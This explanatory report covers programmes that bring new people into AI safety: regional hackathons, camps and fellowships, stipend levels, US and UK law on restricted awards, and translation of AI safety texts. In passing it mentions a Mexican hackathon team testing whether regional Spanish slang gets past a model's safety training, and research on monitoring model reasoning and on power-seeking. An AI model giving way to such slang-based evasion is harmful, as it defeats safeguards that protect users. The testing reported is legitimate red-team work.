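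On Manifund, Condor reports spending $61,004.38 on the camp, but the items in its breakdown add up to $66,436.31, so the cost per participant was either about $2,540 or about $2,770. Condor describes the costs as significantly lower than planned, which fits the smaller total better, since the budget was about $70,000. The budget also included $8,000 in small grants for students' projects after the camp, but the spending breakdown doesn't list them. If Condor never paid them, some of its savings came from the area that worried participants most.

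The camp spent $37,853 on venue and catering and $10,955 on travel. Flying in speakers and housing everyone for a week makes a camp expensive. This one cost $360 to $400 per participant per day, more than the three-month fellowship that later ran in Cape Town, even though the fellowship paid its participants.

### Two months or more: regional fellowships

Unlike the shorter formats, fellowships give participants enough time with a mentor to produce research that might persuade an employer. They vary widely in where fellows work and who can apply.

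| Programme | Where fellows work | Whom it recruits | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATAM Research Fellowship | With mentors, in weekly meetings | Latin Americans only | None found |
| ILINA | Programme based in Kenya | Africans | A general claim of placements |
| Axiom Futures | Bangalore, plus a week in London | People in India | None found |
| Impact Academy | At partner organisations | Worldwide | None found |
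| AISAR | Buenos Aires | In practice, people who live nearby | Papers and some job placements from the wider community |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship | Cape Town | Worldwide | Research posters and an impact report |

In November 2024, *LATAM Research Fellowship* outlined a 12-week programme in which each mentor would lead a team and meet with it for an hour a week. The organisers wanted five mentors in governance and two in alignment, and promised to look beyond traditional credentials. They also invited readers to tell them about similar efforts that had failed. It is unclear whether the fellowship ran.

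ILINA, a research programme based in Kenya, has lasted longer. *Junior Research Fellowship*, a notice for its 2026 round, offers early-career researchers governance and technical tracks. ILINA Program's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* covers social science research methods as well as AI safety governance. ILINA seeks $12,000 stipends and travel money for its fellows in *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, an appeal for donations. It says there that it has helped Africans join leading fellowships and governance organisations, but does not say how many.

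ILINA's choice of topics is more distinctive than its format. Three of the seven areas in ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* concern Africa or the Global South: policy for African governments, the effect of European AI law on the Global South, and ways that advanced AI could cause harm in Global South countries. The other four, including legal protection for whistleblowers and the regulation of AI agents, are not specific to any region. Fellows can therefore choose whether to work on a local question, which seems sensible, because a programme that expected every African researcher to study Africa would close off most of the field to them.

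Axiom Futures, which grew out of Impact Academy, ran a two-month pilot fellowship for aspiring alignment researchers in India in 2024. Fellows worked full-time with mentors from established safety organisations and received a stipend, housing, an office in Bangalore and a funded week in London. The week in London gave them some of the contacts they would get by moving, for much less money. Axiom Futures' *Launching applications for AI Safety Careers Course India* announced a course of eight to ten weeks for students and young professionals, who could then move on to later fellowships.

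Impact Academy instead sent its fellows to the established centres. Its Global AI Safety Fellowship, which accepted applications until the end of 2024, placed people from anywhere in the world with organisations such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the British government's institute. Placements lasted three to six months, and fellows who did well could stay on. This gives newcomers a much more direct route to a job than training at home does. However, fellows needed visas. When these were delayed, Impact Academy let fellows work from its shared offices in other AI safety hubs, which may have their own visa rules.

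The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) runs a fellowship called AISAR on a much smaller budget. BAISH says fellows work 20 hours a week for six months and receive $600 a month plus money for computing. Few people would move to Argentina on those terms, but they suit students who already live in the city. According to BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, six scholars took part in the second half of 2025 and the next round has 15. The wider BAISH community has more than 250 members in its chat group and says it was instrumental in placing at least five of them in full-time AI safety jobs, at employers including Apart Research and 80,000 Hours. The five include BAISH's own directors, and BAISH does not separate AISAR's results from those of its other activities, but few other regional groups have published any job figures.

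The best documented fellowship, on cooperative AI, took place in Cape Town from January to April 2026. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems and people can work together and how groups of AI systems might go wrong. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that AI Safety South Africa ran the programme for ten fellows and accepted about one applicant in a hundred. Mentors came from Google DeepMind, MIT, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, and research managers in Cape Town gave day-to-day guidance.

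Two fellows built Habermolt, a tool for exploring whether AI agents can find out what people think and represent them faithfully in a debate. Another designed a benchmark for how well an agent identifies when it is appropriate to share private information with other agents. A fourth worked on the game theory of how agents might cooperate because they are similar to one another. All of this is AI safety research, and none of it depends on having been done in Africa. The Cooperative AI Foundation published its account two months after the fellowship ended, which is too early to show much about its effect on the fellows' careers.

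AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* put the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow, with stipends making up 46% and accommodation 10%. Ten fellows would cost about $205,000, enough to fund 60 hubs like Bogotá's. This comparison understates the cost of the hackathons, which also relied on unpaid organisers and Apart's central spending. Still, a funder could give ten people three months of close supervision or let some 2,000 people try research for a weekend. Nobody has published evidence on which would produce more researchers.

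### Hosting a programme in a region and recruiting from it

The ten Cape Town fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. If each fellow counts under one country, two to four were African and three to five came from the three rich countries on the list, so most places went to people from outside Africa. In *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025), the UCT AI Initiative had offered to fly fellows in from anywhere in the world and pay them $3,000 a month.

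A donor whose only aim was to bring Africans into AI safety research would find this programme expensive. Its planned cost was $205,000, or about $51,000 to $103,000 for each of the two to four African fellows. Local applicants also competed with more than 1,000 people, including some from Oxford and Stanford, so holding the programme in Cape Town did not make it easy for them to get in. A student there might have had better odds with MATS, which accepted about 5% of its applicants for summer 2026, although the two applicant pools may differ too much to compare the rates.

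AI Safety South Africa also wanted to make Cape Town a cheaper alternative to the British and American centres, meet a growing demand for safety researchers at African universities, and give researchers who struggle to get British or American visas somewhere else to go. Visa barriers are a good reason to host a fellowship in South Africa even if few of the fellows are South African. A Chinese or Sudanese researcher who would be refused an American visa can take part and contribute to the field.

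Hosting can also help local people who never become fellows. The programme employed research managers in Cape Town, including Claude Formanek, a doctoral student at the university there. More than 80 guests attended its closing event. While the fellows were in the country, AI Safety South Africa and the Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University held a workshop where the fellows could meet local researchers. A South African student would normally have to go abroad to make such contacts. Their value depends on whether they last, and three months is a short time to build a research community.

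A second programme in Cape Town, run by PIBBSS, was advertised as a fellowship of about three months starting in November 2026. PIBBSS brings people from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy into AI safety. Regular visiting cohorts could keep local staff employed and make the city a place where researchers expect to spend time. The city could equally become a pleasant base for people from elsewhere during the northern winter. Organisers could help show which is happening by publishing the share of fellows, mentors and staff who come from the region, at almost no cost.

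Impact Academy recruits from everywhere and moves people to the main centres. This is better for people who want a job there soon, but worse for those who cannot leave their families or get a visa. Axiom Futures and AISAR recruit and host people locally, as TARA does. They are the most clearly regional of the fellowships, but they depend on finding good mentors nearby or persuading distant ones to work online.

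### Paid time to follow up

Bogotá's technical teams complained that their strongest mentors were online, while the governance mentors were on site. Most of Colombia's leading technical safety researchers live abroad. Gelves nevertheless concludes that the main constraint on the hub was the organiser's time, rather than talent or money. Participants wanted to continue after the weekend, but Gelves had only evenings and weekends to help them.

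Since June the Bogotá group has held a reunion, individual meetings and a small writing contest, and has posted daily opportunities for beginners. Gelves hopes to do this work full-time if someone will pay for it, so the group is short of time because it lacks money for a salary. A hub can raise $3,430 for a house and food more easily than it can raise a salary, even though a salary may determine whether the 14 people who said they were trying to enter the field get any further. Gelves has an interest in this conclusion, since the post is also a request for funding. Montalvo and colleagues also depended on volunteers, and they too argue that a hackathon's value lies in what participants do afterwards.

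AI tools have reduced the work of setting up an event. Gelves spent about $330 on them and used AI agents to build the website, find community chat groups and draft messages to around 50 professors. Online adverts were much less useful, bringing in one application from 10,000 views for about $180. AI agents can evidently help a single volunteer fill a venue. They seem less likely to replace the person who notices that a promising team has stopped meeting, or who introduces a student to a researcher and vouches for the student.

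BAISH comes closest to the continuous support Gelves has in mind. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey of the region by a Brazilian researcher published in June 2026, describes BAISH's in-person courses, weekly workshops in which members reproduce recent papers, and research sprints, all leading towards AISAR. People who enjoy a hackathon in Buenos Aires can therefore attend another event the following week. Three of the city's seven hackathon entries were in the top 20%, which is not outstanding but is twice the average rate. Members have gone on to publish papers on subjects such as monitoring a model's reasoning.

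A programme can close even when its funding is secure. The same survey reports that Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City have both wound down. It does not explain why, but it warns that nearly all the money for AI safety work in Latin America comes from a few foreign sources, the largest being Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The survey estimates that this funder has given roughly $800,000 to safety work in the region. The two grants to Condor Camp alone total nearly $1 million, so the dependence is probably greater than the survey suggests. When a programme of that size closes, its alumni lose their most obvious source of advice, and the next organiser has to start again.

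### Whether alumni stay

The Brazilian researcher finds that Latin America's programmes mostly "feed people outward". No university in the region has a permanent group working on technical AI safety, so a student who does well at a camp and a fellowship soon runs out of local options. Several Latin Americans now work on AI risk at institutions in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. None of the hackathons, camps or fellowships has published figures on where its former participants live, so the share of alumni who do this is unknown.

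Whether a researcher's departure counts as a failure depends on why a programme wanted to widen entry to the field. If the aim is to find talent, it does not matter where researchers work, and someone who moves from Bogotá to a leading laboratory may do more there than at home. A commenter on the survey, who had looked at careers for young people in Chile, thought that most of the strongest opportunities were in the United States, China, Britain or the European Union. The commenter also thought that people often prefer to work locally without a good argument that they will achieve more that way. This seems right for an individual choosing a first job.

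The region, however, loses a mentor for the next group each time a senior researcher leaves. Emigrants can still help from a distance. In Bogotá, a Colombian engineer at OpenAI gave the closing talk by video and others advised teams remotely from Europe, but participants noticed the difference between remote and in-person mentoring. Researchers who have left also cannot supervise theses at the local university or hire graduates there, and the lack of an adviser held back the students in Rio.

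Some research also depends on local knowledge. One winning team in Bogotá assembled data on attacks that armed groups in Colombia carried out with modified commercial drones. A Mexican team tested whether regional Spanish slang could get past a model's safety training. A Colombian or Mexican abroad could do such work, but would be further from the people and records it relies on. Programmes that want more of this research will need to offer their best alumni jobs in their home countries, but almost none can do so yet.

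## Scholarships, stipends and the law on who may receive them

A fellowship stipend is a fixed payment for living costs that replaces some of the wages a newcomer gives up to attend. Other payments cover travel, computing or a move to another city, and a few can be used for childcare. Most of the larger awards are open to people of any sex, race or region. Some smaller programmes reserve their places for a particular group, which can be unlawful, depending on the group and the country.

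### What the awards pay

LASR Labs, a London programme in which teams of three or four people write a research paper, paid £11,000 for 13 weeks in summer 2026, equivalent to a salary of £44,000 a year. It has raised the payment to £15,000, equivalent to £60,000 a year, for the round from January to April 2027.

Pay at other programmes varies widely. Pivotal Research's *AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow* advertises a nine-week fellowship in London that pays £6,000 to £8,000. Pay for PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026*, a six-week programme on the mathematics of alignment, depends on seniority. MATS provides a total of $12,500 for living expenses, according to Opportunities for Youth's *MATS Research Fellowship 2026* (2026). The AI company Anthropic pays its safety fellows far more, $3,850 a week, according to Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom*.

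| Programme | Length | Stipend per week | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs, summer 2026 | 13 weeks | £846 | Food, office space, travel |
| LASR Labs, early 2027 | 13 weeks | £1,154 | Food, office space, flights, help with visas |
| Pivotal Research, early 2026 | 9 weeks | £667–£889 | Meals, help with travel, accommodation and computing |
| PIBBSS residency, early 2026 | 6 weeks | $1,000–$2,500 | Research retreat, limited remote option |
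| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10–12 weeks | $1,042–$1,250 | Housing, meals, travel, $20,000 for computing |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 | About $15,000 a month for computing |

Anthropic pays its fellows more than three times as much per week as MATS does, but the gap in what fellows can save is smaller because MATS also provides housing and meals.

BlueDot Impact's career transition grants suit people who need longer than a few months. According to its *Career Transition Grants*, BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million across 84 grants, an average of about $63,000. It agrees each amount with the applicant, based on their plan and needs. Recipients must work on the transition full-time, with no part-time job, and send weekly updates. If they find a full-time job early, they return the unspent money. BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's degree or a doctorate.

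BlueDot also makes rapid grants of up to $20,000. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists a total of $4.3 million across 1,359 awards, or about $3,200 each. The grants can cover living costs, computing and conference travel, among other things, and BlueDot takes about five days to decide. Under the much narrower earlier rules in *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, only people on its courses could apply, and the grants did not usually cover their own time, childcare or expensive travel. BlueDot also reimbursed costs, so recipients had to pay them first.

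Open awards still favour some people over others. BlueDot wants applicants for its career transition grants to show evidence of recent action, such as research, writing or professional achievements, and much of this takes unpaid time. BlueDot also cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China, which together have more than a third of the world's people. The restriction concerns where the money goes, so an Indian researcher could presumably receive a grant while living in London but not in Bangalore.

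BlueDot asks applicants what the money would change, such as how soon they could start or how ambitious their plans could be. It does not require them to show that they could not enter the field without its help. This spares people from proving hardship, but some grants will go to people who would have entered the field anyway.

Few awards reserved for a particular group cover living costs. ILINA hopes to cover them for its African fellows. Athena, which restricts eligibility by gender, has offered no stipend.

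### The same stipend in two households

In a hypothetical example, two people win places at LASR Labs on the 2026 stipend of £11,000. One is a recent graduate with £5,000 in savings who spends £1,500 a month in London, including £1,000 on a rented room. Three months cost £4,500, leaving £6,500 of the stipend. Together with the savings, that would pay for more than seven months of job hunting.

The other is an engineer from Leeds, the only earner in a family that spends £3,200 a month. The family's costs over the programme come to £9,600. A room in London adds £3,000, train fares home add £600 and extra childcare adds £1,500. The total is £14,700, so the engineer finishes £3,700 short, before any tax.

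With the stipend rising to £15,000 in 2027, the engineer would finish £300 ahead and could just about afford the programme, while the graduate would save another £4,000. The engineer's main risk comes after the programme. Three months without work would cost the family another £9,600, and hiring for one post in the field took eight months. LASR says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it does not say how quickly they found jobs.

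A supplement for people with dependants would be a cheaper way to help them than a higher stipend for everyone. If 3 of 20 participants supported families, paying everyone an extra £4,000 would cost £80,000, while paying those three an extra £8,000 each would cost £24,000. LASR does not list such a supplement. Organisers would have to ask about people's families, though, and applicants might fear that their answers would count against them. Asking only after making an offer would reduce that fear.

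Comparing LASR's applicants before and after its pay rise could also show how strongly pay affects who applies. If low pay was keeping people out, a larger share of applicants should have dependants or long careers in 2027 than in 2026. The comparison would be rough, because other things also changed between the rounds, including the season. It would still be better evidence than surveys of people already in the field, or the funding worries that Condor Camp recorded among students.

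### Race and Section 1981

In the United States, the legality of private awards restricted by race depends largely on Section 1981, a civil rights provision that gives people the same right to make contracts regardless of race. The best-known recent ruling is the Eleventh Circuit's *American Alliance for Equal Rights v. Fearless Fund Management, LLC* (2024). Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm, ran a contest that offered four businesses $20,000 each and mentorship. Only businesses at least 51% owned by black women could enter. The Alliance, which campaigns against racial preferences, sued on behalf of three business owners who were not black women.

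Fearless argued that the money was a gift. The judges held that the contest was a contract, because winners let Fearless use their ideas, names and images and agreed to settle disputes by arbitration. Fearless had removed the word "contract" from its rules after the Alliance sued, but this did not change the judges' conclusion.

Fearless also relied on an exception for private programmes that correct a clear racial imbalance. That exception does not allow an absolute bar on people of other races, and the contest was closed to business owners who were not black. Fearless replied that those owners could look for money elsewhere. The judges rejected this argument because it would let any funder discriminate as long as some other funder did not.

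Fearless's last defence was that the contest was free speech, expressing its commitment to black women in business. The court held that the First Amendment protects advocating discrimination but not practising it. The judges voted two to one to order a preliminary injunction, which stopped Fearless from closing the contest while the case continued. Judge Rosenbaum dissented because she thought the three owners had not shown a genuine injury.

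The decision concerns what was likely to succeed at trial, and it binds courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, as Patterson Belknap's *Fearless Fund Decision May Impact Race-Based Grantmaking* (2024) points out. But its reasoning applies well to fellowships. Fellows receive money and mentorship and usually promise work or reports in return, which looks even more like a contract than entering a contest does. Pillsbury, a law firm, emphasises the promotional and arbitration terms in the Fearless rules. A gift with no conditions might therefore fall outside the ruling's reasoning, but few fellowships are unconditional.

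Other courts have reached different results. In February 2026 the Sixth Circuit dismissed a similar challenge to grants for black entrepreneurs from Hello Alice, a business support company, because the white truck driver who sued had never applied. Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update (April 13, 2026)* (2026), a law firm's summary of diversity cases, notes that one judge dissented and thought the programme clearly discriminated. The ruling therefore offers little protection to an organiser sued by someone who did apply.

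Eligibility based on region is harder to classify. In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), the Supreme Court held that Section 1981 covers discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics, but not discrimination based on country of origin alone. On that reasoning, a fellowship for people who live in Kenya carries less legal risk for an American funder than one for people of African descent.

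### Sex, universities and employers

Section 1981 does not cover sex, so the Fearless ruling does not apply to Athena's eligibility rule. Women-only awards instead face challenges under Title IX, which bans sex discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money. The Office for Civil Rights' *OCR Interpretation of Title IX and Single Sex Scholarships Clubs and Programs* (2021) is written for institutions with such funding. Title IX does not cover a private mentorship that receives no federal money, but it may cover a fellowship that a university helps to run.

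Anyone can complain to the Education Department. Mark Perry, a retired economics professor, filed complaints against nearly 400 colleges and universities over three years, most of which he had no connection to. His complaints led to nearly 200 federal investigations and more than 100 resolutions, according to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 207*. These figures include complaints about race as well as sex.

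Some of these disputes involved computing. The Association of Title IX Administrators' *OCR’s 2023 Higher Education Resolution Agreements* (2024) covers a complaint about a memorial scholarship at the University of Akron, whose donors wanted to help women overcome barriers to computer science. A successful complaint does not necessarily open a programme to more people. The Illinois Institute of Technology closed its summer computing camp for girls instead of admitting boys, according to The College Fix's *College cancels girls-only computer camp to resolve federal Title IX investigation*.

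A laboratory that employs its fellows must also consider Title VII, which bans race and sex discrimination in employment. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DEI Enforcement Update* lists internships and leadership programmes restricted by race or sex among the riskiest things an employer can offer. State law can go further. The Unruh Civil Rights Act in California, where many AI safety organisations are based, bans sex discrimination by businesses of all kinds, so a women-only programme there could face a challenge even if it does not employ its participants.

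The law on reserved places may change. Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update (August 11, 2026)* (2026) describes a New Jersey case about a lawyers' association that reserved eight board seats for members of certain groups. A state appeals court held that the First Amendment protected the seats as an expression of the association's views, an argument similar to the one that failed for Fearless. In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its opinion on whether to take the case.

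### The federal orders against diversity programmes

In January 2025 President Trump issued two executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. *Fourth Circuit Lifts Injunction on DEI Executive Orders* (Keller, Richards and Krohn) explains that agencies had to end grants that conflicted with the administration's priorities. Organisations that take federal grants or contracts must also certify that they run no DEI programme that breaks anti-discrimination law. A false certification can lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from those who deceive it.

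A district court blocked parts of the orders, but the Fourth Circuit lifted that block on 6 February 2026. Potomac Law's *Fourth Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction on Anti-DEI Executive Orders* stresses that the decision was narrow, because the judges considered only whether the orders were unconstitutional on their face and did not rule on any particular programme. Mentorship for women did not become illegal, but an organisation with federal money now faces a greater financial risk if a court later finds its programme unlawful.

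The legal risk can be large. In April 2026, IBM agreed to pay about $17 million to settle a federal investigation. The government alleged, among other things, that IBM had limited some training and mentoring by race or sex. IBM denied the allegations. A further order in March 2026 requires federal contractors to promise not to treat people differently by race or ethnicity in hiring, contracting and programmes. Its definition of such treatment does not mention sex. Nineteen states and Washington, D.C. sued over the order in June.

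The administration has also lost important cases. In early 2026 it dropped its appeals in cases over letters that had threatened universities' funding. ABC News' *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding cuts* (2026) reports that on 16 November the Supreme Court left in place rulings that the administration had probably violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants to University of California researchers. That lawsuit continues. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that in the same month, judges in another appeals court seemed sceptical of an Illinois non-profit's attempt to block cuts to its grants. As of late 2026, the 2025 orders remain in force, but courts are still deciding how far agencies can go in applying them.

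### Positive action in the United Kingdom

British law allows restricted programmes more readily if the organiser can justify them. Section 158 of the Equality Act 2010 permits "positive action" when an organiser reasonably thinks that people who share a protected characteristic, such as sex or race, suffer a disadvantage, have different needs or take part in an activity at a disproportionately low rate. The measure must be a proportionate way of dealing with the problem. A London organiser could cite women's 31% share of MATS applicants as evidence, though figures for British applicants would be better.

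Section 159 sets a stricter rule for hiring. An employer may favour a candidate from a disadvantaged or underrepresented group over another who is equally well qualified, but may not have a general policy of favouring that group. An AI safety organisation could therefore offer women a training workshop much more easily than reserve a research job for a woman. Section 193 gives charities some further freedom to limit their help to a group named in their governing document.

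Programmes for several groups need more legal care. The UK Supreme Court ruled in April 2025 that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex. An organiser who wants to admit women and transgender people of all sexes would therefore probably need to justify including each group, because the shortage of women alone would not be enough.

### How organisers respond

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to open applications to everyone and advertise them where underrepresented people will see them. LASR did this with *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!* (Nawab, 2026), which invited members of a mailing list for women in machine learning to apply. The message went out on 23 March, a week before the deadline, so a busy reader could easily have missed it or lacked time to prepare. Earlier notice would be an easy improvement.

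Organisers can also choose people by income or region, which works well when the barrier is a lack of money or local training. But using these criteria as a proxy for race is legally risky. In August 2026 the US Justice Department accused Duke University's law school of intentional race discrimination, partly because reviewers had tagged traits such as receiving a federal grant for low-income students. This was the department's finding, not a court's. Organisers who select by financial need should be able to show that the award is meant to address it.

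Hosting a programme abroad changes which laws apply, although an American funder may still have obligations at home. AI Safety South Africa hosted one in Cape Town, though for reasons other than the law.

Outside AI safety, funders are already moving to lift restrictions on who may receive scholarships. The Hispanic Scholarship Fund has opened its awards to all races after the Alliance sued it, but says the lawsuit was not the reason, according to The College Fix's *Hispanic Scholarship Fund will open to all races following lawsuit* (2026). Quinn (2026) reports in *Ky. AG, UofL Foundation Seek to Defy Dead Donors’ Wishes* that a university foundation in Kentucky wants to open scholarships that dead donors left for black and female students. The foundation argues that the scholarships will otherwise have to end, but a judge has refused at least one such request. A founder who restricts a gift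 today may leave successors with the same problem.

Some companies with AI laboratories have also changed their diversity policies. Meta told staff in a January 2025 memo that it was ending its main diversity programmes, citing a changing legal and policy landscape. In February, Google told staff it would stop setting hiring targets for underrepresented groups, and OpenAI replaced a web page about its commitment to diversity with one about "dynamic teams". These were company-wide decisions, and their effect on who joins safety teams is unclear.

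The eligibility changes that AI safety funders have documented are not based on race or sex. BlueDot now pays applicants for their time and has opened its rapid grants to people outside its courses. Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding* describes widening an early-career scheme to include people later in their careers. Such changes could help engineers with families a good deal, and they carry much less legal risk than awards reserved for people of a particular race or sex.

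## Translating AI safety material

Translating AI safety material is meant to lower the language barrier. Translated essays have no eligibility rules or limits on places, so they avoid the legal problems of reserved awards and the competition for fellowships. Translators have published plenty about the texts they have finished but very little about who reads them.

### Choosing and funding translations

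According to the EA Forum's *Translation* index, Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy invited bilingual people in August 2022 to apply for paid translation work. The programme was open to most languages with more than five million speakers. *Update to Open Philanthropy's Translation Program* compares a translator to a miniature copy of the author, because someone who translates a popular essay into French gains some fraction of the author's influence without having to write as well as the author. With hindsight, translators can also pick the one essay in ten, or in a hundred, that turned out best.

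Open Philanthropy looked for those essays partly by checking which texts respondents to its own survey credited with influencing them or introducing them to the ideas. This is a sensible starting point, but the respondents already belonged to a mostly English-speaking community, and the essays that persuaded them may have little effect on readers in other countries and professions, such as civil servants in Hanoi.

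By late 2023 the programme had made about 40 grants totalling around $950,000, an average of roughly $24,000, mostly to people working part-time on one language. Open Philanthropy then stopped making such grants because its team was too small to manage them, and asked instead for full-time teams who would hire translators and check their work. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for effective altruism-related translation projects* puts the total at about $1,766,000 by April 2025, for work in languages including Norwegian, Vietnamese, Hindi and Persian.

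Good Ventures separately lists a grant of $653,072 to Tlön, an organisation that translates and distributes this kind of material. If the two figures don't overlap, they total about $2.4 million, which would pay for nearly twelve rounds of the Cape Town fellowship at its planned cost. Only part of the money went to AI safety, because the grants also covered effective altruism and other catastrophic risks.

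Tlön launched its Spanish library of more than 650,000 words in March 2025. It includes the EA Handbook, an introduction to effective altruism, along with dozens of well-known posts and hundreds of short encyclopedia entries. Tlön planned to add two to four articles a month and to publish translations of important new work within a week of the English version, according to *Announcing altruismoeficaz.net*. Tlön now has similar libraries in Italian, Japanese, Korean and Turkish, and is preparing others in Arabic, Chinese, French and Serbian. It is also translating the scenario *AI 2027* and the appendices of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligent AI.

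Other organisations have translated their own introductory material or relied on supporters to do it. 80,000 Hours' *Translations of our content* includes a German version of its article on preventing an AI catastrophe, dated March 2023, and several parts of its career guide.

### Finding a word for "alignment"

Many AI safety terms have no settled equivalent in other languages, so translators must choose one. "Alignment" is hard to translate because English speakers took an everyday word for lining things up and gave it a technical meaning. A translator can borrow the English word, translate the everyday meaning or try to describe the technical one.

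| Language | Rendering | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 对齐 (*duìqí*) | Lining things up, like text against a margin |
| Japanese | アライメント (*araimento*) | Little, unless the reader knows the English word |
| Spanish | *alineación* or *alineamiento* | Lining things up; *alineación* is also a football team's line-up |
| Russian | *vyravnivanie* | Levelling or making equal |
| Russian | *soglasovanie* | Coordination or agreement |
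| Polish | *wyrównanie* | Levelling ground or settling accounts |
| Polish | *dostosowywanie* | Making something suitable for a purpose |
| Polish | *zgodność* | Compliance or consistency |
| Polish | *wychowywanie* | Bringing up a child |

*对齐的理论、技术与评估*, a survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024), defines the Chinese term as making the behaviour of AI systems match human intentions and values. The Japanese loanword appears in Tohoku University's *AI共生社会研究部門 [Society and AI Research Division]*. A loanword has no misleading associations, but it doesn't help newcomers understand the concept.

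The Polish translations of "alignment" matter more, because they imply different goals. *Zgodność* suggests a machine that follows rules, while *wychowywanie* suggests one that acquires good character through its upbringing. Researchers disagree about which to aim for, and a Polish reader could pick up one answer from the field's name. According to *Translating Everything with LLMs*, Polish effective altruists debated at length before settling on *dostosowywanie*. Polish Wikipedia uses *zgodność*, and a government document uses *wychowywanie*. Someone who searches for one of these words could easily miss material that uses another.

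Other terms can lose a distinction in translation. Chinese normally uses one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a shift in emphasis that is lost in the usual Chinese translation.

To help readers with unfamiliar terms, Tlön labels each article with its main concepts and links each label to an encyclopedia entry in the same language. A Spanish reader can then look up an idea that has no other introduction in Spanish. This works well within one library, but journalists and officials may still use different words.

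### Translating and checking

Open Philanthropy advised project leaders to try out several professional translators on small tasks, keep the best and review their work. It had run a Portuguese pilot to test whether translators needed to know the subject. An intern compared translations by professionals and by bilingual effective altruists without knowing who had done which, and found the best from each group about equally good. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and there was only one judge, but it supports hiring professionals and saving subject specialists' time for review.

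The specialist's role is to catch sentences that read well but are wrong. A Spanish article on alignment from Dataconomy (2025) lists *búsqueda de energía* ("seeking energy") among the behaviours that researchers worry about. The English was almost certainly "power-seeking", a system's tendency to gain influence and resources, and the Spanish word for that kind of power is *poder*. A reader might conclude that the worry is about electricity, and a proofreader who checked only the grammar would probably miss the error.

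South Korea's AI Safety Institute had its own experts prepare a Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of researchers wrote to summarize the evidence on advanced AI for governments. Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026) describes accurate translation and consistent terms as the main aims. The institute also added examples of Korean laws, institutions and technology.

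### Official translations and their timing

The British government, which commissioned the International AI Safety Report, has published only the executive summary in languages other than English. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024), and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* both have summaries in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, the official languages of the United Nations besides English. A student who wants to see the evidence behind a finding still needs the English text.

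The 2025 report came out in English on 29 January, in time for an international summit in Paris. The government did not add the translated summaries to its page until 18 February, a week after the summit had ended. The Korean edition appeared on 4 March 2026, more than a year after the original, when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) was already out in English.

The institute is also preparing a Korean version of the 2026 report. At an event in Seoul in May, its director, Myuhng-Ju Kim, announced that this version would include 26 Korean cases on subjects such as misuse and technical safeguards, according to KDI's *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026). Gathering such cases probably adds to the delay, which the institute could avoid by publishing a plain translation first and adding the cases later.

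### Readers and what they do next

Korea AISI is one of the few publishers with public page-view counts. Its page for the Korean edition had 1,605 views, compared with 970 for *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026), which announced the institute's own quarterly forecast six days earlier. The translation evidently attracted more interest than the institute's usual output. But page views don't measure how many people downloaded or read it, and 1,605 is a small number for a country of about 52 million people.

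Neither Tlön's announcement nor the grant records include reader figures. None of these projects has published enrolment figures for a course that used its translations, or a count of people who entered AI safety research after reading a translation. The survey that Open Philanthropy used to choose texts recorded what influenced people who read the originals, so it can't show that the translations worked.

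An example from early 2026 suggests that it is difficult to get translations to readers. *Starting a Spanish-language AI safety newsletter* (2026) reported that there was very little rigorous AI safety material in Spanish and that many foundational texts had no official translation. Tlön's Spanish library had by then been online for most of a year. The newsletter's founder may have known the library and found it short on AI safety, since much of it concerns effective altruism in general. If not, a motivated Spanish speaker looking for this material had missed 650,000 words of it.

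Open Philanthropy warned that finished translations would not reach readers automatically. Tlön offers every page as audio on the main podcast services and sends a monthly newsletter. Smaller projects often have no such channels. In June 2023, for example, a volunteer posted a link on the English-language EA Forum to an unofficial Spanish translation of Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. People who could not read English were unlikely to see it there.

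Even a widely read translation may not lead to much research. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that people who don't speak English find it harder to turn their interest into work, because of where the jobs and events are. But they are also less likely to have met the same ideas elsewhere, so a translation deserves more credit for those who do enter the field. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Fellowships could easily find out by asking applicants what they first read about AI safety, and in which language.

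### Whether machine translation is enough

Nearly all AI safety researchers can read English, and anyone else can now have a text translated by machine for almost nothing. In April 2025, *Proyectos actuales* (2025), a post on the forum of the software company Discourse, put the cost of translating half a million words at $1.60 with one OpenAI model and 60 cents with one of Google's. At those prices, Tlön's whole Spanish library would cost between about $0.80 and $2.10 to translate. Paying people to translate is therefore justified only if they provide something that machine translation doesn't.

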